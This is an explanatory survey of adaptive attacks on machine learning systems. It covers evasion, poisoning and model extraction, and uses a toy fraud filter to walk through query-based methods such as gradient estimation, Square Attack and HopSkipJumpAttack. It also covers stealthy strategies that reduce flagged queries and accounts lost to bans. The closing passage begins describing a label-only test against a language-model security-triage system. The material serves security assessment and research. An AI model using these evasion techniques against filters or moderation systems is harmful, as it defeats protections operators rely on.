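# Adaptive attacks on machine learning systems: evasion, poisoning and model extraction guided by the target's responses

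## Evasion, poisoning and model extraction by an attacker who learns from answers

A machine learning system gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. To build a spam filter, developers collect messages that people have sorted into junk and legitimate mail, and a training procedure uses them to compute how strongly each word counts for or against a new message. Banks screen payments with similar models. Most people whose messages or payments are blocked cannot look inside the model, but they can send it inputs and see how it responds. An *adaptive attacker* chooses each move based on how the target responded to earlier ones. Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems, has dealt with adaptive attackers since its early days in spam filtering.

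Attackers have different goals. In *evasion*, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model handles it wrongly, without changing the model. For example, a spammer might add innocent words to an advertisement until the filter delivers it.

*Poisoning* means changing the data a model learns from so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose a mail service retrains its filter on the messages its users report as junk. Someone with a few hundred accounts can keep reporting a rival's newsletter until the filter blocks it for everyone.

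*Model extraction* means using a model's answers to build a copy of it or recover its parameters (the numbers set by training). For example, an estate agent could extract a competitor's online valuation tool by entering thousands of addresses and training his own model on the prices it returns. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*, and it is also an ordinary way to make a small model from a large one. It becomes extraction when the original model's owner has not allowed it. Companies that sell access to a model by the query are the natural targets. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on model extraction, reports that attackers have in some cases made nearly identical copies from labels alone.

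The attacks also differ in the harm they do. Evasion damages a system's integrity because bad inputs pass as good ones. Poisoning can do the same, or it can cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Extraction leaves the system working but takes a secret from it, which is why Oliynyk and colleagues class it as an attack on confidentiality. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise lists privacy attacks alongside evasion and poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks.

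### The loop, and the first filter to beat a filter

All these attacks can follow the same loop. The attacker sends something, observes the response, updates a belief about the target, and uses that belief to choose what to send next. Feedback is anything the attacker can observe, such as a score, a label, a refusal, a blocked account, or a drop in the target's performance. The belief may be a full statistical model or just a list of words that got through last time. In extraction, the attacker wants the answers themselves, and the loop closely resembles active learning, a standard training method in which a learner picks the examples it most needs and asks a human expert to label them. In extraction, the target supplies the labels instead of the expert. Poisoning has the slowest loop, because nothing changes until the target has learned from the bad data.

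The first well-known demonstration was in spam filtering. The filters of the early 2000s were mostly Bayesian. They estimated how much more often each word appeared in spam than in legitimate mail, then combined the estimates to classify a message. Paul Graham, an early advocate of such filters, argued in 2002 that spammers could not beat them by padding messages with innocent words. He reasoned that a spammer would need words that were especially innocent for a particular recipient, such as friends' names or job jargon, and had no way to find them.

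John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the Bayesian filter POPFile, tested that argument on his own program and presented the results at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) recounts that he first added random words to a short spam, and the filter let through only 0.04% of the messages. He then gave the attacker feedback by putting a web bug, a small image stored on the sender's server, in each message. A request for the image showed that the message had arrived. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the random words and the outcomes. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam past the first filter.

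The attack took ten thousand messages to reach one inbox, and Graham-Cumming himself called it impractical. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, thought it might be worthwhile against a large organisation whose members share one filter. They also pointed out that a web bug is a noisy signal, since it shows only that something fetched the image. The simple remedy was to use a mail program that does not load remote images, so that nothing is sent back. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, noted with relief that Windows XP's second service pack had made this the default in Outlook Express.

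Attackers could also get spam past some filters without feedback. In a mailing-list post titled *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that he had also gathered uncommon words from web pages near his own email address. His filter treated about 40% of them as purely legitimate, though the method worked less well than the one with feedback. Wittel and Wu had some success with no knowledge of the recipient. When they added 100 common English words to 1,000 test spams, SpamBayes accepted 943 as legitimate, while CRM114 caught every one. Critics objected that the test messages lacked most of the header information that real filters rely on. Graham's argument therefore failed in part even against attackers who had no feedback, but how badly it failed depended on the filter, and these attackers had to guess where those with feedback did not.

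Writers of the time called all of this "Bayesian poisoning", but in modern terms, adding words to get one message delivered is evasion. Poisoning in the present sense appeared in the same years. Stern, Mason and Shepherd put common English words into the spam on which a filter trained, so that the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. In Graham-Cumming's summary of their two tests, the share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. He then tried another poisoning attack, flooding a self-training filter with spams that each contained one nonsense word, to dilute its estimates for every other spam word. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered. Spammers seem not to have used such methods, at least at first. When a later paper described making SpamBayes useless through 1% of its training messages, Mason (2008), in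 *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, remarked that he had not seen spammers use attacks of this kind.

### A toy fraud filter

How much the attacker can learn in each round depends on what the target gives away. A made-up filter with two inputs is enough to show the differences. Let x1 be the size of an online order in hundreds of dollars, and x2 the distance between the billing and delivery addresses in hundreds of kilometres. The filter computes a score

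s = 2x1 + x2 − 6

and blocks the order when s is above 0. It may also report its confidence that the order is fraudulent, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), a formula that squeezes any score into the range between 0 and 1 and gives exactly 0.5 when s = 0. The attacker wants to place the order (4, 2) and knows from experience that (1, 3) goes through.

| Order (x1, x2) | Score s | Decision | Confidence, if reported |
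|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 4 | blocked | 0.982 |
| (1, 3) | −1 | accepted | 0.269 |

The line 2x1 + x2 = 6 is the filter's *decision boundary*, the set of inputs at which its decision changes. Evasion means finding an accepted order close enough to (4, 2) to be worth placing. Extraction means recovering the numbers 2, 1 and −6, or at least a line that gives the same decisions. If the filter retrains on past orders, poisoning means shifting the line until (4, 2) is on the accepted side.

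An attacker with *white-box access* knows the formula and its numbers and can do the algebra without submitting any orders. An attacker with *black-box access* can only submit orders and read the replies, which may include the confidence (*score feedback*) or only "blocked" or "accepted" (*label-only feedback*). If the attacker cuts the order from $400 to $350, the filter still blocks it, so the attacker learns very little from the label. But the confidence drops from 0.982 to 0.953, so an attacker who can see it learns that reducing the order helps.

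A black-box attacker can also use a *surrogate*, a model that the attacker trains or obtains to take the target's place. Other names for it in the literature are substitute, knockoff, copycat and clone. The attacker has white-box access to the surrogate, works out an attack on it, and then tries that attack on the target. *Transfer* is the success of such an attack against the target. Extraction is thus often a first step towards evasion. Graham-Cumming's second filter, trained on which of his test messages got through, was already a simple surrogate.

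### Counting the queries

Graham-Cumming had shown that an attacker could use feedback to beat a filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much feedback the attacker needs. Earlier theory had assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier. Lowd and Meek's attacker, like the attacker of the toy filter, starts with one blocked instance and one accepted instance, and can ask for more labels.

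They also assigned each message a penalty for differing from xa, the message the spammer would ideally send. The penalty for a message x is a(x), the sum over all features of ai·|xi − xa,i|, where ai is the penalty for changing feature i by one unit. The attacker wants the message with the lowest penalty among those the classifier accepts, and a copy of the classifier is useful only to the extent that it helps to find one. Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable, in this adversarial sense, if the attacker can always find such a message with a number of queries that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the numbers involved.

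For linear classifiers with continuous features, like the toy filter, they proved that an attacker can come as close to the minimum cost as desired. The method needs only labels:

1. Start from the blocked instance and change its features, one at a time, to those of the accepted instance. At some point the label flips, and the feature changed last must matter.
2. Halve the interval on that feature again and again until the instance sits almost exactly on the decision boundary.
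3. From there, move along each other feature in turn until the label flips. The distances give the relative weights.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

Spam filters mostly use on/off features, such as whether a word is present. For these filters, deciding whether a given feature can affect the outcome is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. Yet if all changes count equally, an attacker can efficiently find an evasion that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with an accepted message and lists the changes that separate it from the spam they want to send. They then keep undoing changes, or swapping two changes for one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. A good evasion can therefore be much easier to find than a full description of the model, so keeping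 the parameters secret does not by itself prevent evasion.

Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of linear spam filter on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and attacked each filter 1,000 times with each of three word lists. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000, for a list of 1,000 random words, to 261,000, for a dictionary of 23,000; the longest run took almost 6.5 million. The median disguise changed between 10 and 34 words, and more than half the time the attacker came within 17% of the lowest possible cost. These medians exclude the 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other in which the attacker never found the first telling pair of messages, partly because the experiment allowed changes only to the body of the email. The algorithm was designed to make proofs easy rather than to save queries, and Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer with some knowledge of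 the field would need far fewer. Whether anyone could send so many queries unnoticed depends on the *query budget*, the number of requests an attacker can make before cost, time or detection stops the attack.

### A taxonomy, and two meanings of "adaptive"

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as their running example. The first axis is influence. A *causative* attack alters the training, while an *exploratory* attack only probes or analyses the finished learner. The second is specificity, which ranges from a single chosen intrusion to any intrusion that will pass. The third is the kind of violation. An integrity attack gets intrusions accepted as normal, while an availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that administrators may switch the detector off.

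Causative attacks are now called poisoning, and evasion falls under the exploratory heading. Extraction has no cell of its own in the table, since in this scheme information about the learner is a means to an intrusion. But Barreno and colleagues recognized that even a reply as plain as "Request denied" lets an attacker map the space of acceptable inputs. If the attacker doesn't know what kind of boundary the learner draws, this may take a number of probes proportional to the size of the whole space. If the attacker knows the learning algorithm, a few well-chosen probes can be enough. For example, an attacker who knows that the toy filter's boundary is a straight line needs to locate only two points on it. Barreno and colleagues assumed, as is standard in security, that attackers know the algorithm.

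That assumption brings in a second kind of attacker, whose advantage comes from knowing the design beforehand, and the literature calls this one "adaptive" as well. In the first sense an attack is adaptive because it responds to the target's answers. In the second it is adaptive because somebody designed it around a particular defence. The spammers in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, who adjust their approach to whichever spam detectors are popular, fit the second sense, and they need not have sent a single test message. It is clearer to call this a *defence-aware attack* and to keep "adaptive" for attackers who use feedback. (The title of Graham-Cumming's 2004 talk, "How to beat an adaptive spam filter", adds a further use: there it is the filter that adapts, by retraining.)

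Suppose the owner of the fraud filter starts closing any account that submits many nearly identical orders. An adaptive attacker loses two or three accounts, notices the pattern and begins to vary the orders. A defence-aware attacker has read about the rule and spreads the orders over many accounts from the first day. The same person can do both, and a capable one will. The distinction matters most in judging a claim that a defence withstands "adaptive attacks". If the testers ran a standard query algorithm that took no account of the defence, their attacker was adaptive only in that it learned from the target's responses, and the result does not show how the defence would fare against someone who had studied it.

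## Setting the attacker's access and query budget

Anyone who assesses a system for these attacks has to decide how much the attacker can see and how many requests the attacker can make. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to specify the attacker's access. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) compared definitions from several security papers and found that they differ on whether a white-box attacker has the training data. The black-box definitions also vary, with one attacker owning models trained for the same task and another lacking even similar data.

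It is safer to list each part of the attacker's access separately. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) separates what attackers know (training data, test data, parameters, outputs) from what they can alter (training examples, labels, the inputs they submit). For everything the attacker can observe, the assessor should also note how soon the attacker gets it and what resources that takes.

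### What the attacker can observe

For a system like the toy fraud filter, the list might look like this:

| Channel | What the attacker learns | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Whether the last change helped, and by how much | With each reply |
| Label | Which side of the decision boundary the input is on | With each reply |
| Explanation | Which features counted most | With the reply, or on request |
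| Refusal message | That a check stopped the request, and perhaps which one | With each reply |
| Response time | Perhaps which stage handled the request | With each reply, but noisy |
| Account ban | That something about the account looked wrong | When the owner acts |
| Visible ranking | Whether the input now scores above its neighbours | At the next update |
| Behaviour after retraining | Whether planted data moved the boundary | After the next training run |

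An explanation can save the attacker many queries. Suppose the shop tells the customer with the blocked order (4, 2) that the order's size was the main reason. The attacker now knows which input to change. With Lowd and Meek's method, the attacker had to find this out by changing features one at a time. Refusal messages can also reveal which input to change if the shop words them differently for a suspicious address and a suspicious amount.

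Response time gives the attacker information when the system handles hard cases separately. If a human reviews borderline orders, and those take an hour while the rest take a second, a customer who sees only "accepted" or "blocked" can still tell which orders lie near the boundary. A ranking is a coarse score. A seller who edits a listing can see whether it overtakes a rival's, but learns nothing from an edit too small to change its position.

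Bans come late and may have several causes, but attackers can compensate by using many accounts. Spammers mostly create accounts in bulk, according to a news item on the website of HITB, a security conference. They can therefore compare the accounts that a site bans with the ones that survive. Feedback from retraining comes even later. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led anti-abuse research at Google, calls "model skewing" the most common poisoning attack he and his colleagues saw. The attacker feeds a classifier data meant to shift its boundary, but by the time a new version shows the effect, other people's data will have moved the boundary too.

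Some systems expose their model's outputs by accident. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, describe how Proofpoint, an email security company, included its model's outputs in the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed this, sent the service a large number of emails, and used the outputs to train a surrogate model on which they could design evasions. An assessor should therefore check what the system actually sends back rather than rely on the design documents.

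Other systems give attackers almost no feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if attackers get no usable feedback and may not know that a model evaluated their input. Facebook's spam filter comes close, because its decision combines several layers and is delayed. Eykholt and colleagues note that inside a company network, the only sign of detection may be that malware stops communicating with its owner.

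### Flagged queries

A user can upload a thousand holiday photographs to a social network without trouble, while a few forbidden pictures may cost them the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should count these two kinds of query separately. A query is *flagged* if the model puts it in a class that the owner wants to keep out. The cost of an attack is then

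cost = Q_total · c0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number of flagged ones, c0 the basic price of a query and c_flagged the extra price of a flag.

The first experiment tested existing label-only attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and counted a query as flagged if the model assigned it to the class the attacker wanted to escape. In every attack, at least half of the queries were flagged. The Boundary Attack, the oldest of the group, needed a median of 4,555 queries per image, and 84% of them were flagged. RayS, which measures the size of a change to the image differently, needed a median of 328, and 74% were flagged.

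Part of the reason is that many such attacks keep measuring the distance to the decision boundary by halving an interval. That takes the fewest queries, but about half of them land on the forbidden side. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the task to a puzzle in which someone has to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. A person with only one egg must start at the bottom and go up a floor at a time. In the same way, an attacker can start from an accepted input and move towards the forbidden one in small steps until the first flag. With two flags to spend, the attacker can take large steps first and then small ones. For an interval of 1,000 steps, with costs in units of c0, the formula gives:

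| Search | Queries | Flags | Cost if a flag costs 10 | Cost if a flag costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | about 10 | about 5 | 60 | 5,010 |
| Large steps, then small | up to 63 | 2 | 83 | 2,063 |
| Small steps only | up to 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 2,000 |

Debenedetti and colleagues built such searches into existing attacks and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The stealthy version of RayS sent only about two to three times as many unflagged queries as the original. But for attacks that keep the overall (Euclidean) size of the change small, the stealthy versions sent 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total, and the researchers think they are likely impractical.

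They also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. For a given size of change to the picture, the original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the stealthy version needed 311, with 79 flagged. They calculate that on a platform that acts after seven flags, the stealthy version would need about 12 accounts per picture instead of 25. The threshold of seven comes from Meta's published rules, under which a user's seventh violation brings a one-day restriction and the tenth a 30-day one. These account numbers are estimates, since the detector was a paid service that doesn't punish users for submitting bad images. A patient attacker could also wait out a one-day restriction instead of switching accounts. The researchers guess from Facebook's and Twitter's rules that a flagged query is 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary one.

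*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes a method that minimizes the weighted total of queries for any ratio of the two query weights, and reports that it beats the earlier stealthy attacks.

Counting flagged queries more heavily against the budget also changes which channel is worth using. Confidence scores give more information than labels, but the usual score-based attacks gradually modify a forbidden input, so almost every query is flagged. An attack developed on a surrogate model avoids these flags but succeeds less often. If the attacker has to train the surrogate on the target's answers, some of the training examples must be forbidden inputs, and querying the target with them leads to flags again.

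### Working out a budget

The original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. At a limit of one query per second, 100,000 queries take about 28 hours (100,000 / 3,600), so the limit alone would not stop a patient attacker.

Bans can hinder an attacker far more. Suppose a search takes 10,000 queries, half of them flagged, and the owner closes each account after ten flags. The attacker needs 5,000 / 10 = 500 accounts. With the 244 flagged queries that RayS needed, the attacker needs only 25, so the assessor has to redo the calculation whenever a better algorithm appears. These figures hold only if the owner cannot link the accounts and close them together.

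Whether 500 accounts are too many depends on the attacker's budget and goal. A spammer who finds one message that gets through can send it a million times, but a fraudster may need a new search for every order. Accounts may also be cheap for the attacker. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, described the site's attackers as well funded, with full-time skilled staff, compromised accounts and worldwide botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

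The budget should also include the attacker's labour. In a 2021 contest called MLSEC, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. A criminal may well accept 288 more queries to evade the detector sooner. Computing time belongs in the budget too, and Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, ask researchers to include the time an attack runs on the attacker's own machines.

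### How strong an attacker to assume

Many practitioners think that researchers give their attackers far too much access. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no incident that involved gradients, the calculations that show which small change to an input would move a model's output most. They then studied a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found decades-old tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

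This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that attackers use nothing better, because the sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. It excluded any page that the detector confidently classified as harmless. The team's own conclusion about whether real attackers compute gradients was "we cannot prove it (yet)".

Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners what outsiders can do to their systems. They surveyed 271 people who work with AI, each describing one project, and compared the answers with the attackers in published research:

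| Queries allowed or needed | Practitioners' systems | Black-box evasion papers | Extraction papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | about 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Companies tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, whereas most published attacks need a number in between. An attack that needs a few hundred queries also works where there is no limit, which narrows the mismatch. About 29% of the systems allowed at least 100 queries.

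Only 4.1% of respondents let outsiders both see the model and send it inputs, as white-box evasion requires, while 34.6% had systems open to black-box evasion. Only 6.6% had publicly accessible training data. Yet in 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10 to 30% of the data, and in the other three even more. Some companies that keep their training sets closed still collect the data from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before they collect it.

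The survey may understate outsiders' access because it relied on what respondents believed outsiders could see. A company with a leak like Proofpoint's could honestly have answered that it reveals no scores.

Eykholt and colleagues argue in more detail against generous assumptions. One attack they examine hides a hospital employee's snooping from a model that looks for unusual access to patient records. The attack assumes that the employee has the model and knows much of the hospital's access log. Even the version with partial knowledge requires about 24,700 log entries a week, while they estimate that a doctor would see about 140. They argue that someone with that much access could probably bypass the detector altogether.

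They also examined four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Security researchers carried out three of them, and criminals carried out the fourth. In 2018, two fraudsters turned photographs into moving faces, fed them to a Chinese facial recognition system through a modified phone, and issued fake tax invoices. The method was crude, but apparently nothing limited their attempts, so their query budget was as large as any in laboratory studies. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which draws mainly on the same catalogue, likewise finds that many supposed real-world attacks were not malicious or took place in academic research. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that owners of network intrusion detectors do not design them for outsiders to query.

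The opposing view is that a system should not depend on its attackers staying weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, insist that defences must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. They got around seven of the nine defences they examined from one leading conference, all of which had looked sound against the usual methods. Attacks can also come to need fewer queries. Within a few years of the Boundary Attack, researchers had cut the number by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. An attacker's access can change suddenly too. In another of the ATLAS cases, a misconfigured server exposed the source code and credentials of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Criminals do not compute gradients, but *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests they could try random changes and keep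 the best, though it presents this as an assumption rather than a test result.

Incident records cannot settle the argument yet. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, found that the reporting of AI security incidents still lacked practical standards. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), organizations still have no clear way to detect model theft or manipulated inputs, or to trace them to an attacker. Undetected attacks do not appear in incident databases, so the small number of recorded cases is weak evidence of how many attacks occurred.

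Much of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. A company deciding what to fix first needs to know what attackers are likely to do with the access they have now, and the evidence suggests they are more likely to use simple tricks and open query interfaces than gradients. A company deciding whether to rely on a defence needs to know whether it would still work against an attacker with more knowledge or a larger budget, which it can't learn by testing against today's typical spammer. An assessor who has to make both decisions should specify two attackers. For Proofpoint's filter, the first might have seen only whether an email arrived, while the second would have had the scores, as Silent Break Security's researchers did.

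## Measuring evasion by repeated queries

An attacker with white-box access can compute a model's gradient and use it to change the input. An attacker who can only query the model has to find a useful direction by trying small changes and comparing the answers. The number of queries this takes depends mostly on whether the answers include a score. Published counts also depend on how easy the researchers made the task and whether they included failed attacks.

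### Estimating a gradient from scores

The obvious method is to change one number at a time. For the toy fraud filter this takes four queries, one slightly above and one slightly below the current value of each input. But a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels contains 270,000 numbers, so a single gradient would take 540,000 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the numbers at once instead, with a method called natural evolution strategies:

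1. Draw a random vector u, with one normally distributed number for each number in the input x.
2. Query the target at x + σu and at x − σu, where σ is a small step.
3. Multiply u by the difference between the two scores.
4. Repeat for n random vectors, add up the results and scale the sum.

The estimate of the gradient is

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where F is the score the attacker wants to change. A random change that raises the score pulls the estimate in its own direction, one that lowers the score pushes it the opposite way, and one with no effect drops out. Strictly speaking, g estimates the gradient of F averaged over random neighbours of x. For normally distributed noise, that gradient equals the average of F(x + σu) · u / σ, which contains only scores the attacker can observe. Querying in opposite pairs cancels whatever the two scores have in common and so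 makes the estimate less noisy.

For the blocked order (4, 2), with σ = 0.1 and two random vectors, the queries might look like this:

| Random vector u | Confidence at x + 0.1u | Confidence at x − 0.1u | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, −0.4) | 0.9852 | 0.9781 | 0.0071 |
| (0.3, 1.1) | 0.9848 | 0.9788 | 0.0060 |

The formula gives g = (0.026, 0.009), while the true gradient is (0.035, 0.018). The estimate is rough, but both signs are correct, so the attacker can see that both inputs should be reduced. The random method saves no queries with only two inputs, but it saves many on an image, because a roughly correct direction is enough to make progress and finding one takes far fewer random vectors than there are pixels. Ilyas and colleagues report that their method took a hundredth to a thousandth of the queries of earlier gradient-estimating attacks.

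The attacker then takes a step against the gradient:

x_new = Π(x − η · sign(g))

Here sign(g) gives the sign of each component of g, η is the step size, and Π moves any number more than ε from its original value back to that limit. If η = 0.2 and both signs are right every time, seven steps turn (4, 2) into (2.6, 0.6), which the filter accepts. An attacker who is limited to L queries and uses N for each estimate gets L/N steps, so using more queries to improve each estimate always leaves fewer steps.

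### Random search with squares

An attacker can also use scores without estimating a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search, which changes something at random and keeps the change if it helps. Their measure of progress is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Once this margin falls below zero, the model has misclassified the image. The version that limits the change to each pixel works as follows:

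1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each colour channel is randomly ε above or ε below its original value.
2. Pick a square at a random position, and for each colour channel shift the whole square to ε above or ε below the original.
3. Query the target, and keep the new square only if the margin has shrunk.
4. Go on with smaller and smaller squares until the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

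Each round uses one query. The side of the square is the whole number closest to √(p · w²), where w is the width of the image in pixels and p is the share of the image to change. The attacker halves p eight times over 10,000 rounds, the first time after ten rounds. If p starts at 5% in an image 224 pixels wide, the squares shrink from 50 pixels across to 3.

Almost every pixel stays at the limit of the permitted change throughout, so the attacker wastes no queries on small steps. For example, suppose the attacker of the toy filter may change each input by at most 1.5 and tries only the extremes. The first random choice, (5.5, 3.5), gets a confidence of 0.9998. Switching the first input to its lower extreme gives (2.5, 3.5) and reduces the confidence to 0.924, so the attacker keeps that change. Switching the second gives (2.5, 0.5), which the filter accepts on the third query. The shape of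 the changes also helps. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks, a common type of image model that processes small patches, are particularly sensitive to stripes and to squares whose pixels all change by the same amount.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack of its kind. It also achieved higher success rates than white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. One explanation is that some defences only make the gradient misleading, which does not hinder random search. An assessor with full access to a model should therefore also run a score-based attack.

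### Following the boundary with labels alone

Labels are harder to use because they change only at the decision boundary. Ilyas and colleagues built a score from labels by adding random noise to an image many times, querying each noisy copy, and measuring the share that received the label they wanted. This share rises as the image moves deeper into the region with that label, so it can replace the missing confidence score, although each estimate requires many queries.

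The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), needs only the target's predicted label, not a score. The attacker starts with an input that already gets the wanted label and proposes small random moves that tend to bring it closer to the original. The attacker keeps moves that preserve the label and discards the others, adjusting the step size as the attack proceeds. The input moves irregularly along the boundary towards the original, and the attacker learns little from each rejected move.

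Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made better use of the same answers by estimating which way the boundary faces. The description in *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, and the original method come down to these steps:

1. Find any input with the wanted label, for example by adding noise to the original until the label changes.
2. Bisect the line between that input and the original until the input sits almost exactly on the boundary.
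3. Query random points close by, and estimate the direction that leads away from the boundary into the region with the wanted label.
4. Step in that direction, bisect back towards the original, and repeat from step 3.

In its simplest form, the estimate in step 3 is

d = (1 / B) · Σ φᵦ · uᵦ

where the u are B random directions and φ is +1 if a small step in that direction gets the wanted label and −1 if it does not. This is the same idea as the formula for scores, with a plus or minus sign in place of the difference.

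In the toy filter, the attacker starts with the blocked order (4, 2) and the accepted order (1, 3). The midpoint (2.5, 2.5) is blocked, so the boundary lies between it and (1, 3). The next midpoint, (1.75, 2.75), is also blocked, and the third, (1.375, 2.875), is accepted. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the segment, around (1.6, 2.8). This point is 2.53 from (4, 2), the order the attacker wanted to place.

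The attacker now tries five points at a distance of 0.1 from (1.6, 2.8):

| Direction u | Order | Answer | φ · u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1.66, 2.88) | blocked | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | (1.54, 2.88) | accepted | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (1.68, 2.74) | blocked | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | (1.52, 2.74) | accepted | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| (0, 1) | (1.60, 2.90) | blocked | (0, −1) |

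The average of the last column is (−0.56, −0.20). The exact direction away from the boundary is two parts of the first input to one part of the second, so the estimate is only 7 degrees off. A step of length 1 in the estimated direction and a second bisection towards (4, 2) bring the attacker to (1.85, 2.30), at a distance of 2.17. If all further estimates were exact, three more rounds would reduce the distance to 1.95, 1.86 and 1.82. The limit is 1.79, the distance to the closest point on the boundary, (2.4, 1.2). At about 16 queries a round, the whole search down to 1.82 would take about 75 queries.

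An attacker who knew the boundary was straight could skip most of this, but the method also works on curved boundaries, where the best direction changes along the way. How useful the result is depends on how well the measure of distance matches the attacker's goals. A fraudster who wants the most expensive goods and does not care about the delivery address would prefer (3, 0), which also lies on the boundary, to (2.4, 1.2).

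*ADBA* (2024) reduces the bisection needed to compare two directions. The attacker goes the same distance in both and sees which input changes the label, without finding exactly where the boundary lies along either. For example, from (4, 2), a step of 2.2 straight towards (1, 3) ends at a blocked order, while a step of 2.2 in the first input alone ends at (1.8, 2), which the filter accepts. The attacker learns from two queries that the second direction is better, whereas bisecting both would have taken about twenty.

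### How many queries it takes

Ilyas and colleagues made the first large comparison of different kinds of feedback. They attacked Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. For each image, they picked a wrong label at random and tried to make the model output it. Such an attack is targeted, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label.

| Feedback | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
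|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

These figures date from 2018, when one commercial service that Ilyas and colleagues mention charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, an attack would have cost about $22 per image if the service returned full scores, and about $6,500 if it returned only labels.

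Later algorithms needed far fewer queries. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, RayS needed a median of 328, about 8,000 times fewer than 2.7 million, but much of the difference comes from the easier, untargeted task. In targeted attacks, methods that saw only labels still did much worse than those that saw scores in 2023. Suya and colleagues report that with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of images, while attacks with full scores succeeded on almost all.

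More feedback helps an attacker only if the attack algorithm can use it. Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely classes. Of the 164 attacks that Suya and colleagues surveyed, only one was designed for this case. They adapted Square Attack to it and tested it with the top class's score and up to 100,000 queries. The adapted attack clearly beat the existing one, but over most of that range a label-only attack, which ignored the score, did better than both. An owner who tests a system only with attacks made for its exact type of feedback may therefore underestimate the risk.

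### Eight tries against a security-triage model

Most of these counts come from image classifiers. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested label-only feedback on a language model that decides which security alerts human analysts should see. The test used a simulated network modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The system closed any alert that the model judged benign with a confidence of at least 0.7.

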